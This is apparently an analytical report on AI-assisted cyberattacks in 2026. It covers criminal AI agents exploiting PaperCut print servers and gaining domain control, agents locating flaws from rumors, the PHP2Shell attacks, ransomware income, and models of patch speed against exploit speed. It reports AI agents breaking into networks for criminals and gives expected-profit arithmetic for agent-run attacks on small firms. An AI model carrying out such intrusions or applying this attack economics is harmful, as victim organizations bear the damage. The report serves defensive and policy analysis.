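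Disobedience is only one possible explanation. The attacker looked up each target's country in a free database, which may have placed some servers in the wrong country. The files that Blackpoint recovered also show that the list of excluded countries changed during the campaign. A later instruction was to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new target lists, which may mean that the attacker noticed the mistake and tried to correct it. Whatever the cause, an error rate of 4.5% could be serious for a criminal who avoids Russian targets for fear of arrest.

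### From 440 servers to 12 networks

The 440 servers belonged to at least 395 organizations in 48 countries, and 204 of them were in education, probably because schools are heavy users of PaperCut. Most of the break-ins did not lead to control of the victim's network.

| How far the attacker got | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broke in | 440 | 100% |
| Collected credentials | 280 | 64% |
| Took secrets from the operating system or the wider network | 147 | 33% |
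| Became domain administrator | 12 | 3% |

The total of 12 may be slightly low. GreyNoise reports in its timeline that the attacker became domain administrator at the first victim, in Australia, but its table by country lists no such case there.

Where the attacker got full control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes, including seven minutes at one American high school. These times cover only the successes, so they show how quickly an attack can succeed at a poorly protected organization but very little about the other 97%.

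In the 12 cases, weaknesses in the victims' networks helped the attacker. Some victims had not patched two flaws from 2021. At others, the print server already had administrator rights over the whole network or held powerful credentials in its memory. Elsewhere, security software blocked some of the attacker's programs, and a Cloudflare web firewall stopped at least one attack before it reached the server. The agents sometimes found another way in after such a failure, so the defenses may only have delayed the attacks.

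The 3% figure doesn't measure how often agents would succeed against ordinary companies if they kept trying, because the attacker had not followed up on every break-in and GreyNoise's count ends with its last observation. But GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's Zero Energy range in every run, and that contrast is a reason not to apply test results directly to real attacks. Astra is a stronger model and could concentrate on one network with no staff watching it, while the PaperCut attacker spread a weaker model over hundreds of networks, so the difference in results doesn't isolate the effect of the defenses.

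### Flaws that AI found before attackers did

In two other prominent cases, the clearest use of AI was by defenders. In one, an agent made by Hacktron AI found the BeyondTrust flaw. The six groups that exploited the flaw within a week of its disclosure in February 2026 went on to steal data, install more malware and mine cryptocurrency on victims' computers, according to Greig.

Google cites the case in suggesting that attackers may be using AI to exploit patched flaws, but it does not identify AI in any of the six groups' attacks. The first attack came within four days, no faster than in 2018, when people exploited some flaws within hours of a patch. The case is better evidence that AI-assisted discovery gives attackers more flaws to choose from. The agent's owners presumably wanted the flaw fixed, and customers who patched within three days were protected before the first attack that Google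 saw.

Patching within three days would not have been enough for the two critical PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell because, according to Amazon, attacks began four days before the patches were released. The flaws had been in the code for years. In August 2026, an audit that OpenAI paid for used an AI model to show that attackers could exploit them. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports that PHP's maintainers released patches on 21 October, at least seven weeks later, after details had leaked ahead of the planned release.

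One of Amazon's decoy machines had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before public disclosure, according to Moses, a security chief at Amazon. It is unclear how that attacker learned of the flaws or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. Amazon saw more attempts in the hours before the release and suspects that several attackers were involved by then.

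Cloudflare saw thousands of attack attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by late that evening. Amazon concluded that attackers no longer wait long enough for the usual patching deadlines of 7 and 30 days, and that organizations should measure patching times in hours.

The damage grew much more slowly than the traffic. On 22 October, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said that none of the attempts had succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency. The maker of a firewall for WordPress sites had blocked more than 74,000 attempts and probes and found no confirmed break-ins across the five million sites it protects. Japanese banks went offline anyway, so the flaws caused disruption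 before officials had confirmed any victims.

Six days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and breach a network connected to the US government. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also separates the confirmed attacks from the mass exploitation that many had feared. There were millions of attempts but only 24 known compromised firewalls, so the number of attempts was almost useless as a measure of harm. The compromises may even have come from a few careful attempts by a skilled group, separate from the mass of traffic.

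PHP runs on far more servers than PaperCut and drew attacks within minutes of the announcement, but most attackers couldn't get the exploit to work. The PaperCut campaign started four days late and still got into hundreds of organizations. A delay of a few days evidently matters less than whether the exploit is reliable and the targets are still vulnerable. Old software added to the problem in both cases. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026).

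### Rumors and embargoes

Open-source projects often fix serious flaws under an embargo. The maintainers and a few distributors prepare the patch in private, then release it everywhere on an agreed date. This assumes that outsiders who hear about the flaw can't exploit it without knowing the details.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, found that a rumor of a flaw was enough for an AI agent to locate it. If that is often true, an embargo has to keep the flaw's existence secret as well as its details. A careless message could break the embargo, as could an announcement that an urgent release will arrive on Wednesday.

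A rumor about a flaw can save an attacker most of the cost of searching for it. Suppose a program has 200 parts and searching each one with an agent costs $50. Without a hint, an attacker would spend $10,000 to search every part once, and might find nothing. A rumor that identifies the right part cuts the cost to $50. A vaguer rumor still helps, because an attacker who knows that a serious flaw exists has a reason to keep looking after the first few attempts fail.

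This is only one possible explanation for the PHP attack of 17 October. The attacker might have seen the leaked details early or found the same flaws independently. An AI model had already shown in August that the flaws were exploitable, and somebody else may have run a similar search.

Maintainers could respond by shortening embargoes or telling fewer people. Shorter embargoes leave less time for testing, and PaperCut's emergency patches show what can happen when a vendor has no time for its usual tests. If fewer people are told, a distributor who learns of a flaw on the day of release can't start preparing before the attackers do. Madhavapeddy's finding doesn't show how often agents fail at such a search or how vague a rumor can be and still help them. Both are needed to judge whether a two-month embargo is only risky or already pointless.

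### Exploits that attackers wrote with AI

In May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The exploit got around two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering computers. The group planned to use it on a large scale. Google told the vendor, which issued a patch, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

SiliconANGLE calls this the first confirmed case of its kind, but in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google writes only that it believes the attackers developed the exploit with AI. Its analysts had high confidence because the code contained detailed help text, textbook-like formatting and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. The score is better evidence than the help text or formatting, since many people write tidy code with help text, but a criminal would have little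 reason to add an invented score by hand.

The campaign seems to have failed or never properly started. Google says its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, but the attackers had also made mistakes that probably interfered with the exploit.

The same Google report describes a shift toward "industrial-scale application" of generative models by attackers. One zero-day exploit that probably did not work is weak evidence of such a shift. Better evidence came in November, when Google reported that it and Mandiant had caught an AI framework exploiting patched flaws without human input. The investigators found the framework itself, so they did not have to infer its existence from the style of an exploit.

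### Why some attacks become known

The public cases are a biased sample, because investigators usually learn that an agent was involved only when the attacker or the agent makes a mistake. The PaperCut attacker left the working files in public view. In another campaign, whose attacker also used a DeepSeek model, the agent exposed the operation by starting a file server in its home directory, which let Unit 42 read its session logs. Moses reports that between 3 October and 5 November 2026, criminals' agents sent Amazon's decoys requests that contained the agents' own working memory.

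Attackers who avoid such mistakes are much less likely to appear in a case report. Suppose criminals run 100 campaigns with agents, 80 of them carelessly and 20 carefully. If investigators learn of AI's role in 10% of the careless campaigns and 1% of the careful ones, they will know of about eight careless campaigns and probably no careful ones. Readers of the published cases would then see only careless attackers, even though a fifth of the campaigns were careful.

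Large campaigns are also easier to notice than small ones. If each victim has a 1% chance of leading investigators to the attacker, a campaign with 440 victims has a 99% chance of being discovered, compared with 1% for an intrusion into a single company. A spy who uses an agent against one ministry is therefore more likely to remain unknown than a criminal who attacks every print server on the internet.

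Which model attackers use also affects which attacks get reported. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case that the company identified because the attackers misused its own model. If attackers move from closed models to open-weight ones, which developers can't monitor, developers will report fewer cases even if the number of attacks stays the same.

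These biases hide attacks, but others exaggerate what the known attacks achieved. A campaign that never breaches anything leaves no victims to investigate, so failed campaigns are probably missing too. Most of the reports come from companies that sell security products or AI models and have a reason to publicize dramatic cases. GreyNoise and Blackpoint, however, both published the failures along with the fast times.

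### What officials have seen

Government agencies see a wider range of attacks than any one security firm, though they publish less detail. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

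The PaperCut campaign fits that description closely. An organization that had kept its print server off the public internet was safe from it, however quickly the agents wrote their exploit. But many organizations do not follow good practice, and attacks that take less effort are more likely to be tried. A persistent agent can also return to targets that a person would have given up on, as the PaperCut agents did.

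The most striking figures come from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com, 2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7. The PHP flaws can't explain the rise, because Amazon first saw an attack on them after those 16 days had ended.

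Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but the figures count all reported breaches, whether or not AI was used. One break-in at a company that stores data for hundreds of others could produce hundreds of reports, and some of the October reports may concern attacks from September. Even so, reporting habits alone seem unlikely to explain an eightfold increase. Knowing how many separate attackers were responsible and how they got in would be more informative.

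On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, Newsweek reported. "Targeting" can mean anything from scanning a system to taking it over. Attackers tried to exploit the PHP flaws millions of times, for example, with very few known victims.

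## Ransomware income and the cost of an attack

Ransomware groups earn money only when a victim pays, so their income indicates how much they gain from the growth in attacks. In 2025 they named almost 50% more victims than in 2024, but their total income hardly changed. The number of named victims kept rising in 2026, and there are some signs that income rose too.

### Who does the work and who gets the money

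One criminal can run a ransomware attack alone, but specialists often divide the work. Rapid7 (2026) describes a market in which initial access brokers sell access to companies' networks, while ransomware operators focus on encryption and extortion. Others sell subscriptions to fresh passwords from infostealers, programs that copy saved logins from people's computers. Many operators also recruit affiliates, who carry out attacks with the operator's program in return for part of the ransom.

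| Role | How they earn | What agents could do | What still limits income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access broker | Price of each foothold | Find weak machines, break in, sort stolen passwords | Many footholds lead nowhere |
| Affiliate | Share of the ransom | Explore the network, take it over, copy data | Detection and backups |
| Operator | Share of the ransom | Write and maintain the ransomware program | Victims' trust that the group will keep its promises |
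| Negotiator | Fee or share | Read stolen files, draft messages | Victims' willingness to pay |
| Money launderer | Fee | Move cryptocurrency between accounts | Exchanges that refuse or report the money |

By mid-2026, attackers were already using AI for reconnaissance, analysis of stolen data and ransom negotiations (GuidePoint Security, 2026). An agent can do the tedious work of reading stolen files and identify for the negotiator the ones the victim would least want published.

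Ransomware groups spend little on buying footholds in victims' networks compared with what they collect in ransoms. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026) estimates that access brokers, who sell these footholds, received at least $14 million in 2025, while ransoms totaled about $820 million. If AI had made those footholds free, the buyers would have saved less than 2% of ransom income. The $14 million excludes the labor of groups that find their own footholds, so the full saving could be larger.

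The average price of access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm that Chainalysis quotes. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to an oversupply of cheap access and names AI-assisted tools as one cause. It counted 1,127 private offers of access in June 2025, about two and a half times as many as a year earlier. Growth had slowed by January 2026, when it counted 675 offers, 4% more than in January 2025.

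Access to a valuable target can cost far more. In 2025, a member of the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15% of a ransom, and later 25%, for access through a work computer, according to *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), a review from Coveware by Veeam, which advises extortion victims. On a $140,000 ransom, 25% would be $35,000.

After a victim pays a ransom, launderers turn the cryptocurrency into money that criminals can spend. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis's estimate that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Ransoms were about 1% of that, so launderers could probably handle many more of them. Sanctions and arrests limit ransomware income mainly by making laundering riskier and more expensive, and faster AI agents don't change that risk much.

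### More victims, about the same income

Ransoms are easier to count than most criminal income because victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, and anyone can see the transfers. Chainalysis counted $820 million in ransom payments for 2025, 8% less than its current total of $892 million for 2024. These totals grow as the firm identifies more payments. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, and it expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million, so income was roughly flat between the two years.

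Victim counts come from leak sites, where ransomware groups name victims and threaten to publish their data. Rapid7 (2026) counted 8,835 leak-site posts in 2025, up 46.4%. Dividing total ransomware income by these counts gives a rough measure of income per victim.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransoms traced | $892 million | $820 million | −8% |
| Leak-site posts | About 6,035 | 8,835 | +46% |
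| Ransoms per post | About $148,000 | About $93,000 | −37% |

If the 2025 total reaches $900 million, the fall in income per post will be 31%.

Leak sites mostly list victims who refused to pay, because ransomware groups often remove victims who pay. A falling payment rate therefore makes the list longer even if the number of attacks stays the same. Coveware's average payment rate was roughly 30% in 2024 and 24% in 2025. If groups attacked 10,000 organizations each year, up to 7,000 would appear on leak sites at the 2024 rate and up to 7,600 at the 2025 rate. The drop would explain a rise of about 9% in leak-site posts, well short of the 46% rise.

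The payment rate has been falling for years. Coveware by Veeam's seven yearly averages fall from 77.25% in the first year to 24% in 2025. The rate was already below 40% before 2024, so the long decline has little to do with AI agents. Coveware's more recent quarterly figures come from SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025* and two Coveware reports, *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) and *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026).

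| Quarter | Share of victims who paid | Median payment | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 23% | $140,000 | About $377,000 |
| Q1 2026 | 23% | About $300,000 | About $681,000 |
| Q2 2026 | 19% | $150,000 | $1,880,612 |
| Q3 2026 | Just over 20% | $400,000 | $1,025,278 |

The payment amounts fluctuate because they are based on very few cases. Coveware's percentages for industries and company sizes in the second quarter of 2026 are all consistent with a total of 99 cases. If 19% of those victims paid, the median comes from about 19 payments. A few large payments by law firms raised the average to more than twelve times the median.

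Other sources give somewhat higher payment rates. Chainalysis estimates that 28% of victims paid in 2025. Help Net Security reports that in Verizon's 2026 data, ransomware was involved in 48% of breaches, up from 44%, and 69% of the victims did not pay, which leaves 31% who may have paid.

The security firm Sophos (2026) surveyed 2,158 victims and found that 48% of those whose data was encrypted paid the ransom. That seems to contradict all of the figures above, but attackers encrypted data in only 56% of the attacks. If no other victims paid, the rate for all victims in the survey was about 27%.

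Attackers received larger payments but earned less in total from the ransomware cases GuidePoint negotiated. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the firm handled 29 cases in the third quarter of 2026, up from 18 a year earlier. The average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000, but the number of clients who paid fell from nine to about six. Total payments fell from about $2.2 million to $1.9 million, and attackers' income per case fell by 45%.

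### Why more victims refuse

Attackers have shifted toward data theft because it is quicker and easier to hide than encryption. Backups help victims recover from encryption but don't help with theft. Victims who pay after a theft get only a promise that the attacker will delete the files, whereas those who pay after encryption get a key they can test at once. In the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients who faced data theft alone paid.

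Victims have good reasons to doubt attackers' promises to delete stolen data. When police took over the LockBit gang's systems in 2024, they found data that the gang had promised to delete. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer data from Klue, a market intelligence company. Somebody reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a second criminal group turned out to have samples of it and the victims' names.

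The history of the CL0P gang suggests that income depends more on victims' willingness to pay than on the cost of an exploit. In 2021 CL0P used a zero-day in a file-transfer product made by Accellion to steal data from more than 100 organizations. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) puts the reported price of the exploit at a few hundred thousand dollars. It estimates that close to 25% of the victims paid, which probably brought in tens of millions of dollars.

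If an agent had written that exploit for free, CL0P would have saved a few percent of its income at most. In its latest campaign, which exploited the engineering program Windchill, the gang had named about 71 victims by late September 2026, and GuidePoint had confirmed no payments. GuidePoint's explanation is that engineering files create less legal pressure to pay than customers' personal data does. The payments GuidePoint attributes this year to ShinyHunters, an extortion group that also steals data without encrypting it, average about $600,000 per victim.

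Cheap agents could even reduce the share of victims who pay. If agents let inexperienced people run extortion campaigns, more victims will face attackers with no record of keeping promises. Coveware's cases don't yet show a steady rise in such newcomers. The share involving "lone wolves" (individuals and very small groups) rose from 13% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second, then fell to 6% in the third.

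Refusing to pay limits what attackers earn, but it doesn't prevent the damage. Sophos puts the average cost of recovery at $1.7 million. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused an estimated $2.5 billion in economic damage, three times the total ransom payments that Chainalysis traced worldwide that year.

### How much ransomware starts with an exploited flaw

Faster exploits help ransomware groups only in attacks that begin with an exploit. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) provides the most recent evidence that such attacks are growing. Among ransomware cases in which the firm could tell how the attackers got in, the share that began with an exploited internet-facing service rose from 14% in the second quarter of 2026 to 28% in the third, while the share that began with stolen credentials fell from 67% to 47%.

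Beazley Security also received 38% more ransomware reports in the third quarter than in the second. If cases with a known starting point grew at the same rate, there were 138 of them in the third quarter for every 100 in the second.

| How the attack began | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited service | 14 | About 39 |
| Stolen credentials | 67 | About 65 |
| Other | 19 | About 34 |
| Total | 100 | 138 |

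On this estimate, exploits account for about two thirds of the growth, while the number of attacks through stolen credentials hardly changed. Patches may have contributed to the rise in exploits. Beazley Security says it tracks attackers who develop exploits by comparing patched code with the old version, and it reports that the number of published CVEs rose by nearly 80% in the same quarter. It also investigated one intrusion in which AI agents carried out most of the attack, trying several flaws until one gave them access. The figures don't show how many of the other exploits involved AI.

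One firm's cases over two quarters are not enough to establish a trend, and other firms saw a different mix. Coveware found that exploitation declined in the second quarter and phishing became the most common way for attackers to get in. *IR trends Q3 2026* (Johnson, 2026) reports that phishing was still the most common method in the incidents Cisco's response team handled in the third quarter, though not all of these involved ransomware.

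Even on Beazley Security's figures, perfect and immediate patching would have prevented at most 28% of the ransomware cases. Some of the attackers it blocked would probably have bought stolen passwords instead. Verizon found that half of the ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak had that leak in the 95 days before the attack, so recently stolen passwords seem to be readily available.

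The share may be higher for small organizations. Coveware finds that attackers are more likely to break into small and medium-sized companies through unpatched flaws and remote access, while attacks on large companies tend to target particular employees' accounts. Faster exploits should therefore hurt small organizations more.

### What one attempt is worth

A criminal who can try many targets cares about the average profit from each:

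expected profit = (chance of usable control) × (payment rate) × (payment) − (cost of the attempt)

The PaperCut attacker broke into 395 organizations and took full control of 12 networks, a success rate of 3%. If 25% of those victims pay $140,000, Coveware's median payment for the third quarter of 2025, the expected income is about $1,060 per target. At Coveware's latest payment rate of about 20%, it is about $850.

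An agent run cost $168 in the UK AI Security Institute's hardest network test. At that cost, an attacker who takes in about $850 per target would make a profit of about $680. If the attacker instead paid a skilled person $100 an hour for two eight-hour days, each target would cost $1,600 and the attacker would lose about $750. These results depend heavily on how much the victims can pay.

| Payment if the victim pays | Expected income per target | Profit with a $168 agent run | Profit with two days of skilled work |
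|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $91 | −$77 | −$1,509 |
| $60,000 | $365 | $197 | −$1,235 |
| $140,000 | $851 | $683 | −$749 |
| $400,000 | $2,430 | $2,262 | $830 |

An attack run by the agent breaks even at a payment of about $28,000, and one run by a person at about $263,000. Organizations that could pay between those amounts would be worth attacking only with an agent.

At these rates, about one target in 165 pays, so a person who spends two days on each target would need about 330 working days to get one payment. A group with enough computing power could run agents against all 165 at once.

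These numbers are only illustrative, because the $168 comes from a strong model on a test network and the 3% comes from a weaker model's attacks on real networks. A strong agent might succeed more often against small organizations with poor defenses, and an open-weight model might cost far less per attempt.

The payment is just as uncertain. Small victims usually pay less than Coveware's clients, who can afford specialist help. Chainalysis's median for 2025 was $59,556, close to the table's second row. Strictly, expected profit should be calculated from the average payment, which was over $1 million among Coveware's clients in the third quarter of 2026. That would raise the expected income to about $6,200, enough to make even the two days of skilled work profitable, but it would be a mistake to apply that average to a small firm, because payments that large mostly come from big or unusually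 vulnerable organizations.

The formula also leaves out work after the takeover. Suppose somebody spends five days, or $4,000 of skilled time, extorting each organization whose network the agents control. Spread over all targets, that adds about $122 per target. Attacking victims who would pay $140,000 still makes a profit of about $560 per target, but attacking those who would pay $40,000 now loses about $47 per target. Once break-ins are cheap, the cost of extortion largely determines how small a victim is worth attacking, so agents that can negotiate would make the most difference to the smallest victims.

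### Tailored attacks on small organizations

Attackers have long run cheap, indiscriminate attacks on small organizations, but agents can also tailor an attack to a particular one. An agent can find out which software a 40-person company runs, who its suppliers are and which of its files are sensitive, and it can keep adjusting when something fails. Until now, that much effort has usually been worthwhile only against a valuable target.

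GuidePoint expects more frequent losses at organizations that were once too small or obscure to justify a human attacker's time, Hinton reports. It advises companies to revise risk models that treat attackers' effort as a limit. This is a forecast from a firm that sells security services, but one case supports its economic reasoning. *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (Coveware, 2025) describes how the Akira group used one vulnerability to attack a record number of victims between July and August 2025, most of them mid-sized companies. Such campaigns cost little and bring lower ransom demands, but a higher share of victims than average pays, so small victims may be worth more to attackers than their low payments suggest.

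Small organizations are also less able to stop an attack in time. In the Sophos survey, 34% of those with 100 to 250 employees stopped the attackers before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% of those with 3,001 to 5,000.

However, attackers can't keep adding small firms as targets at the same profit. If the number of small firms attacked doubles but the share that pay halves, income stays the same. Tested backups also remove most of the reason to buy a decryption key, however little the attack cost. Each payment also has to go through a launderer, and a fee or risk that is minor for a million-dollar ransom could cancel much of the gain from a $20,000 one.

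### Small victims and total income in 2026

The available data don't show that small victims' share has grown in 2026. The median size of Coveware's clients rose from about 500 employees in the first quarter to 750 in the second, the opposite of what the break-even calculation would predict. Companies with more than 10,000 employees made up 19% of cases, up from 14%, while those with ten or fewer made up about 5%.

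This evidence is weak, though, because small firms are less likely to hire a specialist adviser after an attack. The quarter also had only about 99 cases, so a change of five percentage points represents about five companies.

Accounts also differ on the size of the companies attackers targeted in 2025. Corsin Camichel, founder of the victim-tracking site eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that attackers were shifting toward small and medium-sized companies. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* links the higher median payment to groups focusing on larger victims. Both could be right if attackers hit more small companies but mostly got paid by larger ones. A count of all victims by size would help settle this, but neither the leak-site totals nor the payment data provide one.

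The evidence that the total number of victims has grown is much stronger. For the third quarter of 2026, GuidePoint counted 2,760 victims on leak sites, up 75% from a year earlier, and Beazley Security counted 2,798, up 66%. Check Point counted 2,830. The three totals are close enough that a counting error is unlikely, though all of them rely on the criminals' own claims.

Check Point found 117 active ransomware groups, up from 91 in the previous quarter, and 42 of them had never named a victim before (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*). The ten largest groups accounted for 49% of victims, down from 71% in the first quarter. AI agents could produce this pattern by making it easier to start a group, but police action could too. LockBit's affiliates moved to rival groups after the police operation against LockBit.

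No total is available yet for ransom payments in 2026, but the other figures suggest that income may have risen. Suppose leak sites name only victims who refuse to pay, and the payment rate fell from 23% to 20% over the year to the third quarter. A rise of 66% to 75% in named victims would then mean about 40% to 45% more paying victims. Criminals would have earned more than in the same quarter of 2025 unless the average payment fell by more than about 30%. The average payment rose over that year in both Coveware's and GuidePoint's figures.

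This estimate could easily be wrong. Some groups post old victims again or copy names from rivals, which inflates the apparent growth. GuidePoint's own clients made fewer payments than a year earlier, though the numbers are very small.

Even if income did rise, AI may not be the main reason. *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI appeared in 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026. If the same share applied to GuidePoint's 2,760 victims, about 220 of the attacks involved AI. The number of victims grew by about 1,180 in a year, so AI would explain less than a fifth of the growth even if none of those 220 attacks would have happened without it. The true share is probably higher than 8%, because investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used an agent. But AI would have to be behind more than a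 fifth of the attacks to explain most of the growth.

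## A worked estimate of how faster exploits and faster patches trade off

A ransomware group can use a new exploit only against unpatched systems. The number of those systems depends on how soon attacks begin and how fast the patch spreads. A simple model built for this report combines the two to show which inputs matter most, not to predict any particular attack.

If mass exploitation begins *T* days after a patch and the patch half-life is *m* days, the share of systems still exposed when the attacks begin is

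2^(−*T*/*m*)

The table uses three delays. The first two are Mandiant's average times to exploit, 32 days for flaws disclosed in 2021–22 and 5 days for 2023. The third is the roughly 4 hours the PaperCut attacker took from downloading the patch to breaking into the first organization. The half-lives are Verizon's median time to fully patch a flaw (43 days), the time until Windows Autopatch forces a restart (11 days) and CISA's shortest deadline (3 days).

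| Patch half-life | Exposed if attacks begin after 32 days | After 5 days | After 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 60% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 11 days | 13% | 73% | 99% |
| 3 days | Under 0.1% | 31% | 96% |

The share of systems exposed depends only on the ratio *T*/*m*. If a company cuts its patching half-life from 22 days to 11 while attackers cut their delay from 10 days to 5, that share stays at 73%.

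Faster exploits add little to the exposure of companies that patch slowly. With a half-life of 43 days, 92% of systems are already exposed if attackers need five days, so cutting that time to four hours adds only a few percentage points. For a company with a half-life of 3 days, the same change roughly triples exposure, from 31% to 96%. Murphy and Stone warn that slow companies can no longer aim merely to match today's best defenders, and the table supports this. Moving from a 43-day half-life to a 3-day one cuts exposure by 61 percentage points if attackers need five days, but by only about four points if they need four hours.

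If exploits arrive in four hours, a company would need a patching half-life of about five and a half hours to hold exposure at 60%, or 2.4 hours to hold it at 31%. Few owners of important servers could test a patch that quickly, let alone install it.

The four-hour column applies to an attacker who starts as soon as the patch appears. The PaperCut attacker took about 98 hours from the release of the first patch, which is close to the table's middle column.

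### Refitting the model to real patching records

Verizon's 43 days is the time an organization takes to patch every affected machine, so it is not a true half-life. If a company has 100 such machines and patches a fixed share of the remaining ones each day, getting down to the last one takes more than six half-lives, so finishing in 43 days would imply a half-life of about 6.5 days. But the 43 days probably covers only finished repairs, so patching may be slower than it suggests. The Qualys curve's half-life of about 17 days for 2025 falls between the table's top two rows.

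The model also assumes that patching continues at the same pace forever, while the measured curve flattens. Two groups of systems fit it much better:

share open after *t* days = 61% × 2^(−*t*/12) + 25% × 2^(−*t*/200)

About 61% of the records belong to systems with a half-life of 12 days, and 25% to systems with a half-life of 200 days. Organizations had closed the remaining 14% by the day CISA listed the flaw. The formula stays within about three percentage points of every measured value. The groups are only a convenient description, and Qualys did not sort the records this way.

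The refitted curve also lets us compare two improvements, one in which the quick group patches twice as fast and another in which half of the slow group starts patching at the quick group's pace.

| Share still open after | 4 hours | 5 days | 32 days | 91 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted curve | 85% | 70% | 32% | 19% |
| Quick group's half-life cut to 6 days | 85% | 59% | 24% | 18% |
| Slow group half as large | 85% | 67% | 23% | 10% |

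On the refitted curve, cutting the attackers' delay from 32 days to 5 more than doubles exposure, from 32% to 70%. Cutting it further to four hours raises exposure by only about a fifth. So for the average system in these records, most of the possible harm from faster exploits came with the drop from 32 days to 5, which Mandiant had already measured by 2023, before AI agents could do much hacking.

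Neither improvement helps against an attack in the first four hours. Speeding up the quick group helps most against attacks in the first week, while shrinking the slow group helps most against attackers who keep using old exploits for months.

The refit probably understates exposure in the first days after a patch, because it counts days from CISA's listing rather than from the patch's release. If a patch was a month old at listing and organizations had closed only 14% of the records by then, exposure five days after the patch must have been at least 86%, not the refit's 70%.

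### Adding flaws that attackers use before the patch

Patching can't reduce exposure to a zero-day until a patch exists. If *z* is the share of exploited flaws that attackers use before the patch, the average exposure at the first attack is

*z* + (1 − *z*) × 2^(−*T*/*m*)

VulnCheck's share of flaws exploited on or before publication, 23% in the first half of 2026, is a rough value for *z*. Among the 52 prominent flaws that Qualys studied, the equivalent share was 56%.

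| Share exploited before the patch | Exposure with a 3-day half-life, attacks after 5 days | Attacks after 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 96% |
| 23% | 48% | 97% |
| 56% | 70% | 98% |

Faster n-day exploits raise a fast patcher's exposure less when the zero-day share is higher. With a zero-day share of 23%, cutting the time to exploit from five days to four hours doubles exposure instead of tripling it. With a share of 56%, exposure rises by only 40%. Even instant patching would leave exposure at 23% or 56%, respectively.

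This calculation exaggerates the harm from zero-days because it counts a flaw used against three ministries the same as one used against thousands of companies, and many zero-day attacks stay small until the flaw becomes public. The number of exploited zero-days has also both fallen and risen. SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026) gives 90 for 2025, down from a record of 100, while Google's average of 11 a month for early 2026 would come to about 130 for the year if it continued.

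Maintainers may also choose to disclose more flaws before a patch exists. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that since 26 October the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, so that more people can help assess and fix them. More than 90% of the reports curl received in recent years were below high severity. Attackers can start working on these flaws as soon as the maintainers do, though they may find few of them worth using.

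### Attackers who take time to reach their targets

A system can be exposed without being compromised. When attacks begin within hours, fast and slow patchers look almost equally badly off in the first table, but the fast patcher fixes its systems soon afterward, possibly before any attacker reaches them.

Suppose attackers reach half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *a* days. Once attacks have begun, each system will either receive the patch or come under attack first. The share attacked before it is patched is

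2^(−*T*/*m*) × *m* / (*m* + *a*)

If *m* and *a* are equal, patching and attacking proceed at the same pace, and attackers reach half of the systems that were exposed at the start. The table compares two invented values of *a*, 30 days for a slow campaign and one day for a fast one.

| Patch half-life | Slow campaign, starting after 5 days | Slow campaign, starting after 4 hours | Fast campaign, starting after 4 hours |
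|---|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 54% | 59% | 97% |
| 11 days | 20% | 27% | 91% |
| 3 days | 3% | 9% | 72% |

Fast patching is therefore still worthwhile when exploits arrive in four hours. In a slow campaign, attackers reach 9% of the fast patcher's systems and 59% of the slow patcher's, even though nearly all of both patchers' systems were exposed at the start.

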